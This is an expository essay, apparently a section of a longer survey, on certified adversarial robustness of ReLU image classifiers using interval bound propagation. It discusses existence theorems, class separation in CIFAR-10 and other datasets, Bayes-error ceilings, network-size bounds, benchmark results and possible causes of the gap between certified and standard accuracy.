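Take a finite set of inputs with two labels. Suppose that no closed box of radius ε around a positive input meets one around a negative input. For any point x, let d⁺ be the l-infinity distance from x to the nearest positive box, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest negative box. The function

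f(x) = (d⁻ − d⁺) / (d⁻ + d⁺)

is continuous, because d⁺ and d⁻ are never both 0. It equals 1 on every positive box, where d⁺ = 0, and −1 on every negative box. By the approximation theorem, some ReLU network n is a δ-interval approximation of f with δ = 1/2. Its output interval lies in [1/2, 3/2] on every positive box and in [−3/2, −1/2] on every negative box. Interval analysis therefore certifies every input in the set.

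If there are more than two labels, the network has one output per label, whose target is 1 on that label's boxes and −1 on all other boxes. On each box, the correct output is at least 1/2 and every other output is at most −1/2, so the margin is at least 1.

Wang and colleagues prove a version that starts from a robust classifier instead of separated data. For a finite set of inputs, every continuous two-label classifier that is robust and never reaches its decision threshold on the boxes has an interval-certified counterpart that gives the same labels.

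Let s be the distance between the closest inputs with different labels. The corollary covers every radius ε below s/2, the radius at which boxes around two such inputs first touch. The three-point theorem applies only as ε approaches s/2 and does not restrict any single smaller radius. For a real dataset, we therefore need to compare s with 2ε.

### Distances between classes in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances with an exact nearest-neighbour search. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs in nine broad classes. The last column gives the relative radius α = 2ε/s, computed using only pairs of training images with different labels.

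| Dataset | Usual ε | Closest two training images with different labels | Closest test and training image with different labels | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.30 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.67 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

For CIFAR-10, 2ε is 16/255, or about 0.063, and the closest training images with different labels are 3.4 times that distance apart. At α = 0.30, even the two-ReLU network 1 − R(x) − R(−x) certifies the three points, so the three-point obstacle arises only at much larger α.

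The earlier construction with two hidden layers gives an explicit network that interval analysis certifies on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at ε = 8/255. Each image gets a bump that equals 1 on its box and falls to 0 within a distance of 0.212 − 0.063 = 0.149, so the slopes stay below 7. Each label's output is the sum of the bumps of its images. A bump takes 2 × 3,072 + 1 = 6,145 ReLUs, so the network has about 307 million.

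The table does not cover distances between pairs of test images, which we would also need for the test set. Yang and colleagues offer indirect evidence, though not a proof. They trained standard networks with access to the test images, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 99.99% of them correctly under a PGD attack at ε = 0.031. They also cite other researchers' optimal transport calculations, in which the lowest possible robust error on standard datasets is zero at typical radii.

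The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few bad images. In SVHN, one training image appears twice, with the labels 1 and 5, and another pair is very close because one image is mislabelled. Without three of the 73,257 training images, the smallest distance is 0.094. Restricted ImageNet has two very noisy images and three images that appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

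If an image appears twice with different labels, no classifier can get both copies right. This lowers the achievable accuracy very little, since a network can be correct and certified on all but three SVHN training images, or 99.996% of them. A wrong label on a training image that is far from all others does not lower training accuracy, because the network can reproduce the wrong label. Wrong labels on new images can lower accuracy, because a classifier that has learned to recognize fives will still predict five when a five is mislabeled.

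### Interval analysis does not lower the best possible accuracy

The argument extends to datasets in which some boxes overlap. For any classifier, let S be the set of test images on which it is correct and robust at radius ε. Boxes around two images in S with different labels cannot share a point, because the classifier would have to give that point both labels. By the corollary, some ReLU network classifies every image in S correctly, and interval analysis certifies its robustness at radius ε on all of them. On a finite test set, the highest certified accuracy with interval analysis therefore equals the highest robust accuracy of any classifier.

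Nearly the same holds for a distribution of images. Because it can have infinitely many possible inputs, the boxes around two classes may come arbitrarily close without meeting. But for any η > 0, we can discard inputs with total probability at most η so that the remaining inputs of each class form a closed and bounded set. The boxes around different classes are then a positive distance apart, and the corollary applies. So for any given classifier, some network has interval-certified accuracy within η of that classifier's robust accuracy.

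Any limit on accuracy that comes from the data alone applies to every robust classifier. Interval analysis can limit accuracy further only if the network needed is too large or too hard to find.

### What a fixed sample leaves out

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent. They acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible inputs of each class, while their measurements cover only the images in the datasets.

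None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.063 of a training image with a different label. If the test images are a random sample, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of new images are that close to a differently labeled image among these 50,000 training images. However, a new image could be close to many possible images of another class that are not in the training set.

An experiment in the same paper shows that separation is weak evidence that a network can be accurate on new images. Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images with different labels was 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between the test and training sets. Both exceed 0.063, so there is also a network that interval analysis certifies on every randomly labelled training image at ε = 8/255, although its expected accuracy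 on new images with random labels is 10%. The distances stay large because images with thousands of pixels usually differ a lot in at least one pixel, whatever they show.

In practice, the difficulty is with new images. Yang and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks at ε = 0.031. Under attack, it classified about 93% of the training images correctly, but only 43.5% of the test images. With another training method, TRADES, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) raised accuracy under attack on test images from 48.6% to 52.3% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 43 to 26 percentage points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

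### The Bayes-error bound

The classes may overlap. If an image could show either a cat or a dog, every classifier is sometimes wrong about it. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a distribution.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend this idea to robustness. They blur the distribution by replacing each input with a random point from the box around it, and prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. A classifier's robust accuracy is at most 1 minus the Bayes error of the blurred distribution, because a classifier that is correct on the whole box is also correct at a random point in it. On Moons, an artificial dataset with two-dimensional inputs and known densities, blurring with ε = 0.15 raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%, so no classifier can exceed 90.76% robust accuracy.

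Zhang and Sun get their headline figure from a stricter formula, which gives every point of the blurred distribution its most likely label, blurs the result again, and counts all blurred inputs as lost where different labels now overlap. Elsewhere it counts only the Bayes error. The densities are unknown for images, so they use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump on each example and adds up the humps. This gives a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The best certified accuracy they cite at that radius is 62.84%, from 2023, and a network they trained reached 60.12%.

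The formula does not give a valid ceiling on robust accuracy. Suppose the inputs of one class are spread evenly over [−2, −1] and those of the other over [1, 2], and let ε = 0.9. The sign of x then classifies every box correctly, so robust accuracy can be 100%. But after the first blurring the classes reach −0.1 and 0.1, and after the second they overlap between −0.8 and 0.8. That region holds 13.6% of the once-blurred inputs, so the formula gives a ceiling of 86.4%. The formula counts the perturbation twice because it requires robustness at points that are already perturbed.

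The estimate for images also depends on the width of the humps. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The training images are at least 0.212 apart, so if no hump extends further than 0.05 from its image in any pixel, the ten classes do not overlap even after two blurrings with ε = 2/255. The formula then gives 100%. Wide humps can lower the ceiling considerably. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 without perturbations at only 3.1% to 5.2%, so most of the drop to 67.49% comes from blurring the estimated densities. Trained networks stay below 67.49%, but this does not show that they could not exceed it.

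Zhang and Sun also consider a definition of robustness under which a prediction must match every label that the input and its neighbouring points could have. An input with a 99% chance of being a cat then counts as an error whatever the network predicts, because it could also have another label. The accuracy of their certified network on Moons falls from 84.24% to almost zero under this definition, so figures computed this way do not bound certified accuracy as usually measured.

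They answer the argument from separation by noting that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. This is good evidence that some labels are uncertain. But ordinary networks match the official label on more than 95% of test images, so this uncertainty lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points before any perturbation.

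*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a weaker requirement, in which the label must hold only for most points in the box. Even the best decision rule then has an error of at least the Bayes error for full robustness on a much smaller box. This limit on accuracy also comes from the data and applies to every classifier.

### Network size and new images

Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be too large to build. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the network size needed for robustness on a training sample with the size needed for robustness on new inputs. For N training points with d inputs each, a ReLU network with Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can be robust on the whole sample if the perturbation radius is below a quarter of the distance between the classes. For some distributions,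 low robust error on new inputs requires a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even when a linear function separates the classes.

Data that a linear rule classifies perfectly can still be hard to classify robustly. Take the 2^(d−1) points whose first coordinate is 1/2 and whose other coordinates are all 0 or 1. Label each point positive or negative, then move the positive points up by t in the first coordinate and the negative points down by t. The sign of x₁ − 1/2 now classifies every point correctly, and points with different labels are at least 1 apart. But if t < ε < 1/2, the box of radius ε around each moved point contains its original position, where x₁ − 1/2 is 0. A robust classifier therefore has to store the label of every original position.

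If networks with P parameters can do this for every choice of labels, their VC dimension is at least 2^(d−1). The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks it grows at most like P², so some choice of labels needs about 2^(d/2) parameters. For a small greyscale image with 784 inputs, that is about 10^118 parameters.

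Li and colleagues prove exponential lower bounds on network size for arbitrarily small perturbation radii and for networks that may make some errors. Their argument depends only on the VC dimension, so the bounds apply to every robust network, whether or not interval analysis can certify it. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, with k much smaller than the input dimension d, the required size is exponential in k instead of d.

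They conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new images because practical networks have limited expressive power, not because of the training algorithms. The theorem does not establish this for photographs, because in its construction the perturbation erases the only useful feature. People can still recognise a cat in a photograph they have never seen after every pixel has changed by up to 8/255. A rule of practical size therefore exists for many natural images, though current networks may not be able to represent or learn it.

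Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, refine estimates of how many parameters a network needs to fit N points in d dimensions robustly, as a function of the relative radius α. Their main results use Euclidean distance. If α is below 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough, as for fitting the labels without robustness. For α above 1/(5√d), their upper bound is about Nd²α⁴ parameters.

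For l-infinity boxes with α > 1/2, some datasets provably require at least min(N − 1, d) neurons in the first hidden layer. The case N = d + 1 has a short proof. Label the origin negative and the d standard basis vectors positive. If the first layer has fewer than d neurons, moving the input along some direction v leaves the network's output unchanged. Scale v so that its largest coordinate in absolute value, say the first, is 1. A step slightly longer than 1 − α along v can then lead from the box around the origin into the box around (1, 0, …, 0), because the other coordinates change by less than α. The network gives the same output at both ends of the step, so it is not robust on both boxes.

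The width bound applies to every robust network, with or without certificates. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 (α = 0.30) is outside the bound's range. SVHN (α = 0.67) is inside it, but the bound is for the worst possible dataset, and real images may need fewer neurons.

The amount of training data can be a separate limit on accuracy. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some distributions, the amount of training data needed to generalise exceeds the size of the network needed to represent the distribution. This limit also does not depend on how the network is verified.

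Requiring interval certification can make a network larger. For a finite sample the increase is small, since the network of bumps uses about 2Nd ReLUs, roughly the same as the parameter count of Li and colleagues. The earlier size bound based on the hardness of 3SAT is a stronger limit for classifiers that must also be certifiable on new inputs, though nobody has shown that it affects image classifiers. That bound applies only to networks certified with interval analysis or another fast method, not to networks that rely on a complete verifier.

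## What trained box-certified models achieve

In 2018, the best network that Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds had a standard accuracy of 49.49% on CIFAR-10 test images and a certified accuracy of 32.04% at ε = 8/255. In June 2026, Melis and colleagues reported 53.69% standard accuracy and 35.84% certified accuracy at the same radius. That certified accuracy was the highest of any ReLU network in their comparison, and 3.8 percentage points above the 2018 result.

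The table gives certified accuracy, with standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly) in brackets. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | ε | Best ReLU network | Trained on interval bounds alone | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.53% (99.25%) | 98.26% (98.87%) | (99.50%) |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.98% (98.85%) | 93.80% (98.54%) | (99.50%) |
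| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.08% (79.21%) | 55.99% (67.49%) | (91.27%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.84% (53.69%) | 35.28% (48.51%) | (91.27%) |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.19% (40.06%) | 19.82% (26.77%) | (47.96%) |

The figures for the best ReLU networks come from Melis and colleagues, and the others come from CTBENCH, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues. All these networks use the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, with roughly ten million parameters. Melis and colleagues train with two loss terms. One is the classification loss computed from interval bounds, and the other trains the network's outputs on attacked images to match those of an adversarially trained network on the unaltered images.

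None of these certified accuracies was computed with intervals alone. Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Mao and colleagues tried intervals first, then CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds, and then ran the complete verifier MN-BaB for up to 1,000 seconds on each remaining image.

Other networks trade off standard and certified accuracy differently. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, also uses an adversarially trained network to help with training, and reaches 81.59% standard and 64.43% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, has the highest certified accuracy at 40.39%, with 54.84% standard accuracy. No SortNet output can change by more than the largest change in any pixel, so a prediction is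 certified if its margin exceeds 2ε.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods by a single pair of standard and certified accuracies, because every method can trade one for the other. They tuned all the settings of each method together and mapped the full trade-off. Their networks beat the earlier published results for two leading methods on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. They also found that recent progress is smaller than reported, especially at large radii.

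### Intervals against a complete verifier

Mao and colleagues certified each of their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with both intervals and a complete verifier. The table shows four of their six networks, which differ in how much of the training loss comes from intervals.

| Training method | How it uses intervals | Certified by intervals | Certified by complete verifier | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
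| IBP | on the whole box | 54.22% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| TAPS | in the early layers, with attacks on the rest | 28.22% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | on a small box around an attacked image | 12.12% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | as 1% of a loss that is otherwise from attacks | 0.62% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The six networks' ranking by interval-certified accuracy is exactly the reverse of their ranking by the complete verifier. The network with the highest certified accuracy under the complete verifier has almost none under interval analysis. The highest accuracy certified with intervals is 54.22%, about ten points below the highest from the complete verifier.

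By the corollary in the previous section, some ReLU network has interval certificates for every image that the complete verifier certifies for the MTL-IBP network, so this ten-point difference is not a limit of interval analysis itself. Training has not produced such a network.

Better verifiers would raise certified accuracy only slightly. At 8/255, certified accuracy is within 0.8 points of accuracy under attack for all six training methods, so attacks succeed on almost every image without a certificate. On CIFAR-10, MN-BaB and a second complete verifier disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

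The larger loss is in the accuracy of the networks themselves. With adversarial training, the same design reaches 78.95% standard accuracy and 42.48% under a strong attack at 8/255, although its certified accuracy is about zero, as on MNIST. The MTL-IBP network reaches only 54.28% standard accuracy and 36.02% under attack.

### Measuring how tight the bounds are

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* introduces propagation tightness, τ, which is the width of the smallest box that contains the network's outputs divided by the width that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that its bounds are far too wide.

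For a network of L linear layers without ReLUs, τ has a formula. If the input box has half-widths ε, the two output boxes have the half-widths

- |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε for the smallest box,
- |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε for IBP,

and τ is their ratio for each output. The smallest box takes absolute values after multiplying the matrices, so terms of opposite sign can cancel first. IBP takes them before multiplying. For the earlier example of twenty linear layers whose interval bounds are 1,024 times too wide, τ is 1/1,024.

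With two layers, input j affects output i along one path through each hidden neuron k, and the path's weight is the product of the two weights along it. IBP is exact on every box if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have weights of opposite sign. Non-negative weight matrices satisfy this condition, as do some matrices with mixed signs.

The condition is restrictive if no weight is zero. Any two inputs and two outputs are connected by four paths through each hidden neuron. The product of all the weights along these paths is positive, because each of the four weights involved appears twice. In an exact network, each path has the same sign as the matching entry of the combined matrix W₂W₁, so the product of those four entries is also positive. The signs of one row and one column therefore determine all the others. With ten inputs and ten outputs, we can choose only 19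 of the 100 signs.

Zero weights remove this restriction. If the first layer is the identity, the second can be any matrix and IBP is still exact. The result therefore limits dense layers more than sparse ones.

For a ReLU network, the measure uses the same formula after removing the neurons that are inactive at a given input. It compares how fast the two output boxes grow as the input box expands from that input. In a small MNIST network, this local value differed from the exact one by less than 0.5% on average for radii up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

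The local tightness measure does not capture the exactness of the bump networks in the earlier sections. Their ReLUs are switched off around each data point and the output is flat, so both boxes have width 0 and the ratio is undefined. Tightness depends on whether the signs of active paths agree, while the constructions behind the theorems rely mainly on switching neurons off.

### What training does to tightness

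Before training, IBP bounds are very loose. With random weights, the terms for d hidden neurons have random signs, so their true sum grows like √d, but IBP sums their absolute values, which grows like d. For two linear layers, the ratio of the expected exact width to the expected IBP width is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons. This ratio shrinks exponentially with depth. At initialization, the bounds are about √2 times tighter for a wide two-layer ReLU network than for a linear one.

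Training on interval bounds changes this by orders of magnitude. The next table shows results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, with each training method at two radii. IBP-R is adversarial training with a light interval-based penalty, and its accuracies come from earlier work.

| Training | τ at 2/255 | Standard | Certified | τ at 8/255 | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks only | 0.001 | 81.2% | not measured | 0.007 | 69.3% | not measured |
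| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Standard accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. Certified accuracy is highest for the loosest of the three certified networks at 2/255, but for the two tight ones at 8/255. In CTBENCH, too, certified accuracy at small radii fell steadily as tightness rose, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At large radii there was no clear relation.

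The tightness of a network's interval bounds depends mainly on the size of the box propagated during training, and much less on the radius to be certified. SABR propagates only a small part of the full box, so it can train for a given radius without forcing the bounds to be nearly exact.

These measurements count against the claim by Mirman and colleagues that lost precision explains the gap in accuracy. At 8/255, IBP training makes the bounds almost exact on the data (τ = 0.977), yet the network certifies only 31.0% of the test images. A more precise analysis would not fix these networks' low accuracy under perturbation.

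### Width and depth

A linear example gives a theoretical reason to expect interval-trained networks to need width. Suppose a linear layer compresses many inputs into k numbers and a second layer reconstructs them. If the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the layers can reconstruct every point exactly, but the boxes around the points grow. For a random subspace of a high-dimensional space, the smallest box around the output is about √(2k/π) times wider than the input box, and the IBP box is about 2k/π times wider. For k = 100, these factors are 8 and 64. If the hidden layer is as wide as the input, it can copy the input, and neither box grows.

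The experiments confirm that width helps, but the gains are small for large networks. In a fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP for MNIST at ε = 0.1, widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and slightly lowered tightness, from 0.871 to 0.803. For the seven-layer convolutional design, widening the layers two- or fourfold raised certified accuracy in ten of eleven comparisons across the three datasets, by at most 1.16 percentage points. The exception was IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it fell from 34.17% to 33.98%.

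For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images that intervals certify kept rising as network width grew from half to 16 times the usual size, but by smaller and smaller amounts. This share measures how well a network fits its data.

Depth had a different effect. Among networks with 3 to 13 layers, the share of certified training images peaked at seven layers and then dropped. Tightness fell as depth increased to seven layers, then rose.

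This drop occurred even though suitable 13-layer networks exist. After a ReLU, every value is at least 0, so an extra layer with identity weights and another ReLU passes both the values and their intervals through unchanged. A 13-layer network with wide enough extra layers can therefore reproduce every interval of a 7-layer one. The best 13-layer network thus fits the training images at least as well as the best 7-layer one, but training did not find it.

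### Four candidate causes

The remaining gap could come from too few neurons, training that fails to find good weights, an interval loss that regularises too strongly, or too little data. The table lists changes related to these causes, with certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after each one.

| Change | At 2/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Double the width (SABR) | 62.84% to 63.28% | 34.12% to 34.95% |
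| Improve tuning and implementation (IBP) | 52.85% to 55.99% | 34.97% to 35.28% |
| Reduce the weight of the interval loss (IBP to MTL-IBP) | 55.99% to 64.41% | 35.28% to 35.41% |
| Penalise large weights, to reduce overfitting (IBP) | 55.45% to 55.99% | 35.28% to 34.36% |
| Replace the best ReLU network with SortNet | 65.08% to 56.94% | 35.84% to 40.39% |

Repeated runs in CTBENCH differed with a standard deviation of up to 0.7 points, so some of the smaller changes may be chance.

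Doubling the width gains less than a percentage point at either radius, so a moderate shortage of neurons is not the main problem. The networks could still be far too small. The explicit network that certifies all CIFAR-10 training images needs about 307 million ReLUs, and nobody knows how much smaller a certifiable network with good accuracy on new images can be. The adversarially trained networks show that the seven-layer design can represent more accurate classifiers, but not that it can represent ones that are also certifiable.

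The depth experiment is the clearest evidence that training fails to find good weights, because the better network in that comparison provably exists. Gains from tuning also support this explanation. At 2/255, better settings and corrected code raised the certified accuracy of plain IBP training by more than three percentage points with the same architecture and bounds. On TinyImageNet, similar changes raised CROWN-IBP from 17.93% to 22.14%. Tuning has helped little at 8/255, however, so if better weights exist there for networks of this size, adjusting the current methods does not find them. Finding such networks is computationally hard in the worst case, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it for image classifiers.

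**Over-regularisation** is the cause with the strongest support at 2/255. Reducing the weight of the interval loss from 100% to 1% adds more than eight points of certified accuracy and more than eleven of standard accuracy. Melis and colleagues found the same pattern on TinyImageNet. As they lowered the weight from 0.05 to 0.0005, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy first rose and then fell sharply.

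At radius 8/255, the best weight Mao and colleagues found for the interval loss was 50%. This weight raised standard accuracy from 48.51% to 54.28% but barely changed certified accuracy. Strong regularisation therefore explains part of the lost standard accuracy at this radius, but very little of the missing certified accuracy.

The interval loss also need not conflict with accuracy. Scaling up the outputs of the bump network that certifies every training image makes this loss as small as desired. The conflict arises in networks of practical size trained in the usual way, which achieve tight bounds by aligning the signs of their weights.

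Interval-trained networks seem to underfit, and more images would not help a network that cannot certify those it already has. If a lack of data were the main obstacle, these networks would certify far more training images than test images. Mao and colleagues found overfitting with the settings from earlier papers, and they increased the penalty on large weights until training and test performance roughly matched. But at 8/255 the best penalty was zero for all six certified training methods, and adding one to IBP training lowered performance by almost a point.

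Data may become the obstacle once training improves. It already seems to be one for the adversarially trained networks of Yang and colleagues, which did far better on training images than on test images. De Palma also cites work in which generated images improved networks that, like SortNet, are built to limit how fast their outputs can change.

Some images may be hard for every method, perhaps because their labels are uncertain, which is the concern behind the Bayes-error bound. All six networks in CTBENCH at 8/255 failed to certify 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, whereas only about 766 would be expected if their failures were independent. But these networks share their architecture, their training images and their use of intervals, so they could fail together on images that a different method would certify. At least one of them certifies each of the other 4,794 images, or 47.94%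 of the test set. This is not an achievable accuracy, since choosing the right network for each image would require knowing its label, but it shows that each network fails to certify many images that another one certifies.

SortNet certifies 40.39% of the same test set at 8/255, so neither the labels nor the amount of training data forces certified accuracy down to 35.84%. By the corollary to the approximation theorem, some ReLU network has interval certificates for every test image that SortNet certifies. De Palma's suggestion that ReLU networks "may have fundamental limitations in this regime" therefore cannot be true of ReLU networks in general, but it could be true of those small enough to train, or of the ways people train them.
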